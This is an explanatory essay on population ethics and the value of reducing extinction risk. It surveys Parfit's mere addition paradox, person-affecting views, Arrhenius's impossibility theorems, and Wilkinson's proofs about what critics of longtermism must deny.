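# Population-ethics impossibility results and the value of reducing extinction risk

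## Why extinction is a hard case for population ethics

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live, or which people. A couple deciding whether to have a child and a government setting climate policy both face such choices. Human extinction is the extreme case, since there would be no more people after it. How much worse it would be than other disasters depends on questions that philosophers have argued about since the 1970s without agreeing.

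Extinction would kill everyone alive, most of them early and perhaps horribly, and almost nobody disputes that this would be terrible. It would also prevent future generations from existing. People disagree about whether this is a loss at all, because those generations would never die or be around to miss anything. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that many people think the deaths are only part of what makes extinction so terrible. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time, but in that case others will outlive them.

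To distinguish the two losses, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. If deaths are what matters, they are right: with eight billion people alive, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is only 80 million. Parfit thought the second difference was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is a few thousand years old, so the last 1% of deaths might prevent nearly all of human history. He expected classical utilitarians to agree because of the lost happiness. He also expected agreement from people who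 care little about sums of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world.

Parfit was right about how most people compare these outcomes, at least until someone prompts them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave 1,251 British participants a version of his comparison with 80% in place of 99%. Of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was the greater one. The figure was 47% when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, 50% when the text reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and 77% when it described a wonderful future for the survivors. In an American sample, the baseline was 19% and sterilization made no statistically significant difference. So some people overlook the additional loss from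 extinction until a researcher points it out, but about half of the British participants who got the reminder still gave that loss less weight than the deaths.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover devised a case in which humanity goes extinct without any killing. Everyone alive takes a pill that makes their lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile, so humanity ends with a contented last generation. Jeff McMahan thinks this would make things worse, and that explaining why requires referring to the people who could have had good lives but will never exist. Roberts (2025), who discusses the case at length in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees that merely possible people matter morally, but denies that their never existing is a loss that counts against an outcome.

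Some people also doubt that the future lost to extinction would be worth having. Mogensen cites David Benatar, who argues that it would be better if there were no more people, and others who point to what humans do to animals. Their doubt is partly about how the future will go, whereas McMahan and Roberts would still disagree even if every future life were excellent.

### Outcomes, prospects and "better"

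An outcome is a complete way the world could go, described by who ever exists and how well each life goes. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a policy that cuts the chance of a nuclear war from 2% to 1% replaces one prospect with another. A well-being level is a number for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. The position of zero on this scale matters when the number of people varies. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023), in *Population ethics under risk*, set zero at a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. When two outcomes contain equally many people, moving the zero changes both totals by the same amount, so zero could just as well be a life that is merely okay.

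A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others when the number or identity of people differs. "Better" here means better from no one's point of view in particular, which is different from "what we ought to do". In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) stressed that he was not using "worse" in the sense that applies to agents and acts; an outcome can be worse simply because more people suffer or die young. Someone can believe that Glover's pill would make the world worse and also believe that no couple has a duty to have children, just as someone can think five deaths worse than one and still refuse to kill one person to save five.

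Utilitarianism is a theory of right action, so someone can reject it and still have views about which outcomes are better. Critics of concern for the far future often reject utilitarianism and suppose that this settles the matter. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, quote John Rawls, a critic of utilitarianism, who thought that an ethical doctrine that ignored consequences would be "irrational, crazy". Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, proves results about people who dismiss the long-term future on moral grounds, and he too makes claims only about what is better.

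### Total, average and person-affecting views

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. On the average view, it is that sum divided by the number of people. Person-affecting views start from the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. The strictest version, which Greaves and Ord call presentist, counts only people who exist at the time of the decision.

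These views differ on Glover's pill. The well-being levels below are Roberts's, and the head counts are chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | No pill | Everyone takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 present people | 8 each | 10 each |
| 90 future people | 10 each | never exist |
| Total well-being | 980 | 100 |
| Average well-being | 9.8 | 10 |
| Total for present people only | 80 | 100 |

On the total view the pill is a catastrophe, but on the presentist view it is an improvement, because it makes ten people better off and the other ninety don't count. The average view also narrowly favours the pill, but only because the table leaves out past people. Greaves and Ord define the average over everyone who ever lives, and most people in history had harder lives than ours. If we add a hundred past people at level 2 to both columns, the average becomes 5.9 without the pill and about 2.7 with it, so the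 average view now opposes the pill. On the average view, then, extinction is bad if and only if the lives it prevents would have raised the average across all of history, and the number of those lives has no value of its own.

Many people find the presentist view too strict, since it gives no weight even to the suffering of people who will certainly be born next year. Milder person-affecting views count future people once it is settled that they will exist. People who hold any of these views are reluctant to treat the creation of a happy person as an improvement. Philosophers call this reluctance the intuition of neutrality. It is the part of these views that matters for extinction, because the second loss consists entirely of happy people who never exist.

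### The non-identity problem

We usually can't say that careless policies harm future people or that careful ones help them, because policies affect who comes into existence. Any large policy alters when people meet, move house and conceive, and even a split-second delay in conception would very probably bring a different sperm cell to the egg, resulting in a different person. Parfit points out that few of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or motor cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies the point to climate policy. Serious action today will bring about a different and better-off set of people in the 23rd century, but it will very probably not make any particular person living then better off than they would otherwise have been.

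In Parfit's Depletion case, a community uses up certain resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for the next two centuries and then much worse for many centuries after that. The people living in the bad centuries have lives worth living and would never have existed under conservation, so Depletion is worse for none of them. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, Depletion isn't worse, and hardly anyone can believe that. Parfit found the result disturbing enough to write that it should, if possible, be concealed from the people deciding about nuclear energy. He thought they would choose better if they kept falsely believing that a risky policy would be against the interests of the people killed in a future disaster.

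A few philosophers accept that such choices are not wrong. Others argue that a choice can harm a person without leaving them worse off than they would have been. A common response is to give up the person-affecting idea and compare outcomes impersonally, by the quality and quantity of the lives in them, regardless of who lives them.

In Depletion, one set of future people replaces another, whereas extinction leaves no future people at all. A person could hold that if there are people in 300 years, it is better that they be well off, whoever they are, and still see nothing bad in there being nobody. The non-identity problem is a strong reason to care about the quality of the future even when no particular person benefits, but the conclusion that there should be future people needs a further argument.

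### What an impossibility result proves

The total view avoids the non-identity problem, but it implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, ten billion people with a very high quality of life would be a worse outcome than some much larger population whose lives are all barely worth living (Parfit imagines nothing but "muzak and potatoes"). Most people find that hard to accept. A good part of population ethics since 1984 consists of proofs that any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and also handles Depletion must give up something else.

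An impossibility result is a proof that a set of principles, each attractive by itself, cannot all be true together. Parfit's mere addition paradox is the standard example. The numbers here are only illustrative:

- A: 100 people at level 10.
- A+: the same 100 people at 10, plus 100 others at 4, who live across an ocean that nobody has yet crossed.
- B: all 200 people at 8.

Most of us would say that A+ is not worse than A, because the extra people have lives well worth living and their existence is bad for no one. Most of us would also say that B is better than A+, because the better-off group loses 2 each and the worse-off group gains 4 each, so B has both more well-being and more equality. Yet most of us think B is worse than A, because everyone in B is worse off than anyone in A. These three beliefs cannot all be true. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better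 than A+, which contradicts the first belief.

The argument does not require the groups to be equal in size. If the extra group is 10,000 people at level 1, and the final outcome has all 10,100 people at 1.2, the same steps imply that a vast population with very poor lives is no worse than A. More people will want to reject the second step in this version, where a hundred people lose nearly all their welfare so that 10,000 can gain a fifth of a unit each.

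"At least one belief must go", as Parfit put it, but the proof does not settle which. One could say that inequality makes A+ worse than A, deny that B improves on A+, which seems to mean caring most about the best-off, or accept that B is not worse than A. Parfit warned against rejecting a belief merely because it conflicts with the other two, since the same is true of each of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of dealing with that conclusion, from revising the notion of a life worth living to simply accepting it. A result of this kind therefore shows what someone would have to give up to keep a given belief, rather than refuting any particular one, and people with different convictions will give up different beliefs.

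The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has spent much of his career making the bill harder to avoid, by proving conflicts among weaker and weaker principles. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses five, here in rough form:

- If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
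- A slight gain for one person does not outweigh drops from excellent lives to barely good ones for some large enough number of people.
- A slight loss for one well-off person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- Adding people with good lives, however many, is at least as good as adding some number of people with miserable ones.
- Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

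No population axiology satisfies all five. The total view fails the last, because enough barely good lives will outweigh any amount of misery.

Some philosophers have tried to escape such proofs by denying that "better than" is transitive. On their view, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Arrhenius replies that one can rebuild the theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and the result is a situation in which every available act is forbidden. Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that the conflicts also return under uncertainty, when one ranks prospects instead of outcomes, given the modest assumption that one prospect is better than another if it turns out better however the uncertainty resolves. Wilkinson's results belong to the same tradition, but he starts from a different belief, that helping people alive now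 always comes before a small chance of improving the far future.

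## What someone who dismisses the long-term future has to deny

Longtermism is the view that, in at least some of the most important decisions people face today, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill popularized it in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues from three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. Several critics replied that longtermism is mistaken as an ethical view. If they are right, we can reject it without working out how many future people there will be or how much we could do for them.

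### The moral case against longtermism

The philosopher Kieran Setiya sets out the longtermist's arithmetic in *The New Moral Mathematics*. If humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present size, 8 trillion more people will live. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves 8 million lives in expectation, so anyone who simply adds up well-being should prefer it to saving a million people today. Setiya replies with the intuition of neutrality, which holds that extra lives don't make the world better by themselves, however many there are. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Steele (2022) in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, that "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake".

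Longtermists can accept neutrality about creating people and still argue that a great many people will exist anyway, and that we could make their lives better. Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, replies that the better future would have different people in it (the non-identity problem). He adds that these people would not benefit from existing, since existence is never better for a person than non-existence, so we cannot make the far future better for anyone in particular. Plant calls the people of the far future "hypothetical" and asks whether anyone can harm James Bond, though he concedes that being fictional isn't quite the same as being hypothetical.

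The two arguments are much stronger together than apart. If creating happy people is no improvement, and replacing one set of future people with a happier set benefits nobody, then as long as future lives are worth living, nothing in the far future weighs against a benefit to someone alive now, however many people that future contains. The underlying reason, which Wilkinson attributes to both Setiya and Plant, is that favouring the present is better for some people and worse for no one.

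Other critics object to the whole approach. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, denies that it is coherent to ask in the abstract whether more happy people would be a gain, and thinks philosophers should "dissolve not solve" the puzzles of population ethics. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, want researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of extinction risk. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the field's dominant approach rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that don't represent most people's values.

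Wilkinson counts all of these writers among those who think longtermism would be false even if the facts were more favourable to it, but this fits some of them better than others. He quotes Cremer and Kemp as calling the non-utilitarian case for a strong form of longtermism weak "for now", which leaves room for a better one. He also cites other philosophers who reach longtermist conclusions from average, egalitarian and risk-averse views. Impossibility results are harder to use against Crary, because they start from principles about which outcomes are better, given how well off each person is, and she would probably refuse to start there. She would then have to explain in other terms, presumably those of justice, what is wrong with leaving later generations badly off.

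### In-Principle Longtermism

Wilkinson wants to identify a claim that anyone must deny if they reject longtermism without looking closely at the facts. He still lets the critic rely on three facts that are too obvious to ignore, each stated in a version that favours the critic.

We can always do something for people alive now, and Wilkinson assumes that we can benefit every one of them, with certainty, and by as much as we could otherwise benefit future people. He admits that this isn't true, but assumes it to make helping present people as attractive as possible.

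Attempts to improve the far future usually fail. Wilkinson puts their chance of success at 1 in 1,000 at most. His example is a modest donation to a group that campaigns against nuclear proliferation. The donation will hardly change what the group does, and the war it is meant to prevent may never happen anyway. He allows for possible exceptions, such as investing money for people in later centuries to spend when they need it most.

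If we succeed in making the future better, the people who live in it will be entirely different from those who would have lived in the worse one. The critic can therefore rely fully on the argument that nobody would be worse off in the worse future.

In-Principle Longtermism is the claim that, for some outcome O and some probability *p* of at most 1 in 1,000, there is at least one pair of prospects of the following kinds in which the Future prospect is better:

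- Present prospect: for certain, an outcome in which everyone now alive has higher well-being than in O.
- Future prospect: with probability 1 − *p*, outcome O. With probability *p*, an outcome in which the people now alive are exactly as well off as in O, but none of the future people are the same as in O, and they may be better off.

As worded, the definition puts no limit on how badly off future people are in the Present prospect. This makes it too easy to satisfy, since almost anything is better than a small gain now followed by centuries of misery. The claim is only interesting if those future people have okay lives, as they do in Wilkinson's proofs. The definition also drops the assumption that the two gains are equally large. The gain to each future person may be far bigger than the gain to each person alive now, and some of the proofs need it to be.

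A longtermist needs only one pair that works, so someone who denies In-Principle Longtermism has to reject every pair, however good the future and however small the sacrifice. Suppose the choice is between one slightly nicer lunch for everyone alive, for certain, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a trillion future people have wonderful lives instead of okay ones. The critic must say that the second prospect is not better, even if the trillion becomes a trillion trillion. They need not say that it is worse, since they could call the two incomparable (neither better, nor worse, nor equally good).

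This standard may seem unfair to a book reviewer, who might only have meant that longtermism fails in anything like our actual circumstances. That weaker position doesn't require denying In-Principle Longtermism, but it does depend on facts about our circumstances, such as how many people are likely to live and what we can do for them. Accepting In-Principle Longtermism also doesn't make someone a longtermist, because it could be true even if nobody ever faces a choice between two such prospects.

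### Great Present, Okay Future

Most of the disagreement appears even in a comparison without risk. The smallest version has one present person, *p*, and two future people, *f1* and *f2* in one outcome and *g1* and *g2* in the other. A 1 means a great life, a 0 means an okay life, and a dash means the person never exists.

| | *p* | *f1* | *f2* | *g1* | *g2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Present, Okay Future | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
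| Okay Present, Great Future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Okay Present, Great Future has two great lives and the other outcome has one. Only *p* exists in both, and *p* is better off in Great Present, Okay Future. The people called *f* have okay lives there and would otherwise not exist, so that outcome isn't worse for them. The people called *g* miss out on great lives, but if Plant is right, this isn't bad for them. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, then Great Present, Okay Future is not the worse of the two.

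Neutrality does no work here, because both outcomes contain three people. The whole case for the present depends on the premise that an outcome must be worse for someone in order to be worse. (The futures can also differ in size, which becomes important once extinction is a possibility.)

Wilkinson notes that this is a simplified form of Parfit's Depletion case. Great Present, Okay Future corresponds to using up the resources, and Okay Present, Great Future to conserving them. The critic's position is easier to defend in the table, where *p* gives up as much as each future person gains and a reader might reasonably hesitate. Very few readers hesitate over Parfit's story, where the early gain is slight and the later loss is large. Yet the critics' argument applies in the same way to both. A critic who thinks conservation is better in Parfit's case has already accepted that some great future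 is better than some great present, and can no longer appeal to the premise that a worse outcome must be worse for someone.

That critic can still reject In-Principle Longtermism. The great future in the table is certain, whereas the one in the Future prospect has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance, and someone could hold that chances so small never justify giving up a sure gain. A critic can therefore object on grounds of who exists or on grounds of risk, and Wilkinson's results show what each objection would commit the critic to.

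### Critics who dispute the facts

Steele, who argues that neutrality doesn't protect anyone from longtermism, thinks the debate should turn to whether we face the extreme choices that longtermists describe. The answer can change what we should do, even on the total view. Suppose we can either give one unit of well-being to each of the 8 billion people alive or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving one unit to each future person. On the total view, the two options are equally good if 8 trillion people are still to come, which is Setiya's figure. If only 30 billion are still to come, the gamble has an expected value of 30 million units, compared with 8 billion for the other option, so even a strict utilitarian would help the people alive today.

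The figure of thirty billion future people is a serious estimate. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (David Thorstad, 2023) takes it from demographic work by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculated that if fertility worldwide settles at 1.66 births per woman, the population will shrink and only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill's figure of 50 quadrillion assumes that humanity stays at ten billion for five hundred million years. Thorstad grants that the projections may be wrong, and a forecast of birth rates over two thousand years deserves little trust. But longtermists often start from the number of people the Earth could support, and he sees little reason to expect the population to stay near that number.

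Thorstad also argues that longtermists understate how hard it is to secure such a long future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if 10 quadrillion lives lie ahead, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. But those lives are spread over ten million centuries, and to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving them all, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. Even a constant risk of 1% per century would reduce the expected number of future lives from Bostrom's 10 quadrillion to about 100 billion.

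Thorstad develops the point in a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, with a simple model. Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and carries an extinction risk of *r*. If we survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises our chance of surviving it by *fr*. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, and even eliminating it is worth only one century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future we can expect if we survive is proportionally shorter.

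The model assumes that later centuries are as dangerous as this one. If the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there, surviving the next few centuries could secure an enormous future, and reducing the risk now would again be hugely valuable. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is poor. Much of his disagreement with the longtermists is over this hypothesis.

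Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question a different factual assumption. Parfit thought extinction far worse than a war that kills 99% of people, partly because the survivors of such a war could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, ask whether the population would in fact recover. They accept for the sake of argument that the value of an intervention depends mainly on how many people it adds in the long run, and then compare three models of fertility:

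- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land and other resources each, so they have more children until numbers recover.
- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A catastrophe that kills half the population leaves it half as large indefinitely.
- In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, survivors are richer, which makes children more affordable. They also earn higher wages, which makes time spent on children more costly. With standard parameter values, a shock that kills more than about 13% of people leads to an even larger percentage drop in the long run.

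Only the Malthusian model guarantees that the population would recover after a catastrophe. Most economists consider that model irrelevant to modern fertility, though Alexandrie and Eden think its conditions could return. If norms determine fertility instead, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people would also prevent 99% of future lives, and killing the remaining 1% of people would add only the final 1% of the loss.

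Alexandrie and Eden then propose saving lives now as a rival to extinction prevention. Bed nets save a life from malaria for about $5,000, and another $40,000 would give the survivor an average share of the world's capital. In the Barro-Becker model, doing both makes the population permanently larger. Using an estimate of 10^24 future lives by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, they calculate that $100 spent this way adds 275 billion lives, over a thousand times as many as Greaves and MacAskill expect from $100 spent on biosecurity. They don't ask anyone to believe the figure, since it requires their model of fertility to hold indefinitely. Nearly all of those 275 billion people would live in the far future, so the argument doesn't support neglecting the long term, but if Alexandrie and Eden are right, longtermists may have to fund bed nets.

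A person could also combine a moderate moral objection with the factual ones, as Thorstad recommends. Someone who counts each future person as a hundredth of a person alive today accepts In-Principle Longtermism, since a large enough future would still outweigh the present. But if 30 billion people are still to come, they count as only 300 million, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping them will rarely justify giving up much now. Plant is close to this position. Besides his moral objection, he doubts that anyone can steer the far future, and he remarks that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, 300 years is short compared with a million.

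## Anonymity, Same-Person Pareto and comparability

A critic who thinks that no future, however large or good, could make up for a worse present does not need population forecasts. Wilkinson has three results about this position, none involving risk. All three concern the comparison between Great Present, Okay Future ("Great Present") and Okay Present, Great Future ("Great Future"). The critic must hold that Great Future is never better, however many people each contains, so a single exception would refute the position.

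### Better on total, average and equality

Suppose Great Future contains three future people instead of two. If we write the present person's well-being first, the comparison is between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1).

| | Great Present (1, 0, 0) | Great Future (0, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Variance | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Variance is the average squared distance of people's well-being from the mean, so lower variance means a more equal outcome. Great Future does better on all three measures. Under the principle Wilkinson calls Average-Total-Equality Dominance, any outcome that does better on all three is better overall, so the critic must reject that principle.

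The proof needs the extra person because, with only two future people, the variance is 0.22 in both outcomes. Two great lives and one okay life are as spread out as one great life and two okay ones. The variances are also equal at any population size if the two futures are equally large. Wilkinson therefore lets the population of the great future grow, so that the okay lives in the present make up a shrinking share of the total and the variance falls towards zero. He notes that other measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, would also work.

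Wilkinson presents the principle as the claim that nothing matters except total, average and equality. It is slightly weaker than that, since other things could matter as long as they never outweigh all three together. Total, average and various egalitarian views satisfy it, but total prioritarianism doesn't. Total prioritarianism gives a unit of well-being more value the worse off its recipient is, which can be modelled by adding up the square roots of people's well-being levels. Ten people at level 16 then have a value of 40. A hundred people, half at level 1 and half at level 2, have a value of about 121, even though their total is lower (150 against 160), their average is far lower and they are less equal.

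This doesn't help the critic much, because prioritarians also prefer (0, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0). If anything, their view favours possible people. Holtug points out in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People* that it seems to make creating a person at some positive level better than giving the same number of units to someone already at a positive level. If we value each person's welfare at its square root, creating a person at level 16 adds 4, while raising someone from 9 to 25 adds 2. Holtug thinks this makes prioritarianism even more demanding than total utilitarianism.

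Still, prioritarianism is a respectable view that rejects the principle, as do some person-affecting views. Wilkinson accepts that the critic may not lose much by giving it up.

### The same lives in a different order

His next result does not use totals or averages. Both outcomes again have three people. Priya is alive now, Frank and Flora exist only in Great Present, and Gus and Gita exist only in Great Future.

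| | Priya | Frank | Flora | Gus | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Great Future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

Under Anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if we can pair the people in one with the people in the other, one to one, so that both members of each pair have the same well-being. Great Future and Rearranged each contain two great lives and one okay life, so they are equally good. Rearranged contains the same people as Great Present, and Frank is better off in it while Priya and Flora are no worse off, so it is better by Same-Person Pareto. By transitivity, Great Future is better than Great Present.

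The proof works whenever the two futures are equally large and contain more people than the present does. If 8 billion people are alive now and 80 billion will live in either future, Rearranged gives great lives to everyone now alive and to 72 billion of the future people who have okay lives in Great Present. If there were only 8 billion future people, Rearranged would be the same as Great Present, and the two outcomes would be equally good.

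The proof requires only that one person's great life can be at the same level as another's. It doesn't add up well-being across people, so refusing to do so doesn't avoid this argument for longtermism, though critics often suppose it does.

Same-Person Pareto is very hard to reject in this case. Some egalitarians think a gain for one person can make an outcome worse by increasing inequality, but (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) have the same variance. The principle also doesn't apply when different people exist, so accepting it doesn't commit us to a view on whether Gus and Gita miss out on anything.

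Anonymity is more tempting to reject. The usual case for it concerns people who exist either way. It would be odd to think it better for Alice to have the good life than for Bob to, merely because she is Alice. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, calls this weak impartiality, on which it doesn't matter which members of a population have which welfare levels. On strong impartiality, it also doesn't matter who is in the population. The proof needs strong impartiality because it replaces Gus and Gita with Frank and Flora, and a critic could accept the judgement about Alice and Bob without accepting that replacement.

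But the extra step assumes little beyond weak impartiality. Suppose we start with Great Future and replace Gus and Gita with Frank and Flora at the same level, leaving Priya as she is. Most people would say that this makes the world neither better nor worse. Priya is now at 0, and Frank and Flora are at 1. Great Present has the same three people, so weak impartiality implies that (0, 1, 1) is as good as (1, 1, 0), which is better than (1, 0, 0). A critic who accepts weak impartiality must therefore deny that equally happy strangers are interchangeable, even when both are centuries away.

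A critic might instead defend partiality towards nearer generations. Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that such partiality can justify pure time preference, giving less weight to people's well-being because they live later. Most moral philosophers reject this preference. Mogensen's reasons are agent-relative, like a parent's reasons for favouring her own child. A parent can have such reasons without believing that the world is better when her child does well than when another child does. Partiality might therefore justify helping Priya, but it gives no reason to deny that Great Future is the better outcome.

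### Comparability instead of Anonymity

Wilkinson expects many critics to reject Anonymity, so his third proof replaces it with Same-Number Comparability. Under this principle, if two outcomes contain the same number of people, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. The principle does not determine which is better, and it does not apply to populations of different sizes. The proof adds a third outcome and a sixth person, Hana.

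| | Priya | Frank | Flora | Gus | Gita | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Great Future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Third Outcome | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Any two of these outcomes have exactly one person in common, and that person is great in one and okay in the other. The critic's view is that when someone goes from great to okay while two okay strangers give way to two great ones, the result is never better. Applied to each pair, this gives three comparisons:

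1. **Great Future is not better than Great Present.** This is the original claim, with Priya as the person in common.
2. **Third Outcome is not better than Great Future.** Gus is the person in common, and he is better off in Great Future. If the others there were both okay, and the others in Third Outcome were both great, the critic's view would apply directly. In fact one of the others in Great Future is great, and one of those in Third Outcome is only okay. Both differences make Third Outcome look worse by comparison, so by Same-Person Pareto and transitivity it still can't be better.
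3. **Great Present is not better than Third Outcome.** Frank is the person in common, and he is better off in Third Outcome, where the other two are okay. In Great Present only one of the others is great, which is less than the critic's view allows for, so again it can't be better.

All three outcomes contain three people, so Same-Number Comparability rules out incomparability. If Great Future isn't better than Great Present, then Great Present is at least as good as Great Future. In the same way, Great Future is at least as good as Third Outcome, and Third Outcome is at least as good as Great Present. These rankings form a cycle, so by transitivity all three outcomes must be equally good.

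Raising Flora from 0 to 1 in Great Present gives an outcome in which Priya and Flora are great and Frank is okay. By Same-Person Pareto, this outcome is better than Great Present. Great Present is as good as Third Outcome, so by transitivity the improved outcome is also better than Third Outcome. But in Third Outcome Frank is great and two strangers are okay, while in the improved outcome Frank is okay and two other strangers are great. The critic claims that the great future is never better in pairs of this kind, and so must give up Same-Number Comparability, Same-Person Pareto or transitivity.

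The final step addresses a critic who would call Great Present and Great Future equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to Great Future would make it better than Great Present. A critic who thinks the future never outweighs the present, however good it is, therefore can't call them equally good.

### Extra weight for people alive now

In the table, Priya lives now and the others live later, but the proof treats Gus as the present person in one comparison and Frank in another. Wilkinson justifies this with the other half of Same-Person Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes at the same levels, the outcomes are equally good, whenever those people live. We can therefore move Gus into the present and Priya into the future without changing how good Great Future is.

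Giving extra weight to people alive now, as a critic of the move might, violates Same-Person Pareto. Suppose the critic counts the well-being of present people double. In one outcome, Priya lives now at level 1 and Frank lives three centuries later at level 0. In another, Frank lives now at 0.1 and Priya lives three centuries later at 1.1. Both are better off in the second outcome, but the critic's weighting ranks it lower, with a total of 1.3 against 2 for the first. Wilkinson credits the general observation to the economist Tyler Cowen.

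Gus could in principle have lived at another time, even though the time of conception affects who is born. An embryo can stay frozen for years, and the same embryo could in principle develop either now or in three hundred years.

*Equity between overlapping generations* gives a further reason to doubt that the living should get extra weight. It proves that if a ranking is utilitarian about everyone alive at any given time, and satisfies Pareto, transitivity and an independence condition, it must weight everyone equally, regardless of date of birth. Lives overlap, so a grandmother gets the same weight as her grandchild, who gets the same weight as her own grandchild, and so on to people born centuries from now.

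Some people think that timing matters in itself, but not in a way that helps the critic. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) imagines four civilizations that each last a thousand years. If they exist at the same time in different galaxies, he isn't troubled that the space beyond them is empty. If they exist one after another, it bothers him greatly that the universe will be empty after the last one, and he would want us to make significant sacrifices to prevent this. Anyone who shares this reaction has a reason to reject the second half of Same-Person Pareto, but also a reason to care more about the distant future.

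The critic could reply that Priya matters more because she exists whatever we choose, not because of when she lives. The proof is then simpler, because it doesn't have to move anyone through time. Gus exists in both Great Future and Third Outcome, and Frank exists in both Third Outcome and Great Present, so each has the same status in his comparison that Priya has in hers.

### Better for some and worse for no one

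Many critics think not only that Great Future isn't better than Great Present, but that Great Present is better, because it is better for Priya and worse for nobody. But the same reasoning implies that Great Future is better than Third Outcome, because of Gus, and that Third Outcome is better than Great Present, because of Frank. The three outcomes then form a cycle, each better than the next. This argument doesn't use Same-Number Comparability, so rejecting that principle would not avoid the cycle.

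Temkin published a cycle of this kind in 1987. Since each comparison in it depends on a single person, one might hope to avoid the trouble by asking for more support. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, therefore considers a much more cautious rule. An outcome is better only if it is better for all but one of the possible people, and the exception has no preference for the other outcome, for instance because they exist in only one of the two. Here is Sakamoto's construction for three possible people:

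| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Each outcome is better than the next for two of the three people, and outcome 6 is better than outcome 1 for persons 2 and 3. Sakamoto proves that such a cycle exists for any number of possible people from two upwards, so even a rule that requires the support of all but one person in a billion would produce cycles. He thinks the Pareto principle may therefore have to apply only when exactly the same people exist in both outcomes. Wilkinson restricts it in this way, and the restricted principle no longer supports Great Present over Great Future.

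### Treating different people as incomparable

The critic can escape the third proof by making the weaker claim that the two outcomes are incomparable. Consider a ranking on which one outcome is at least as good as another if and only if the same people exist in both and nobody is worse off in the first. This ranking satisfies Same-Person Pareto and transitivity, but it leaves Great Future and Great Present incomparable, so Great Future is not better. Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, attributes the refusal to compare outcomes with different people to the philosopher David Heyd.

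The escape works only for narrow person-affecting views, on which Gus is simply a different person from Frank. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, contrasts these with wide views, which pair up different people as counterparts and treat them as if they were the same person. If Gus is Frank's counterpart and Gita is Flora's, then in Great Future Priya has one unit less and two others have one unit more each, which most people would call an improvement. Thornley also illustrates a drawback of narrow views. They permit us to create Unhealthy, whose lifetime well-being would be 1, even when we could instead create Healthy, whose lifetime well-being would be 100.

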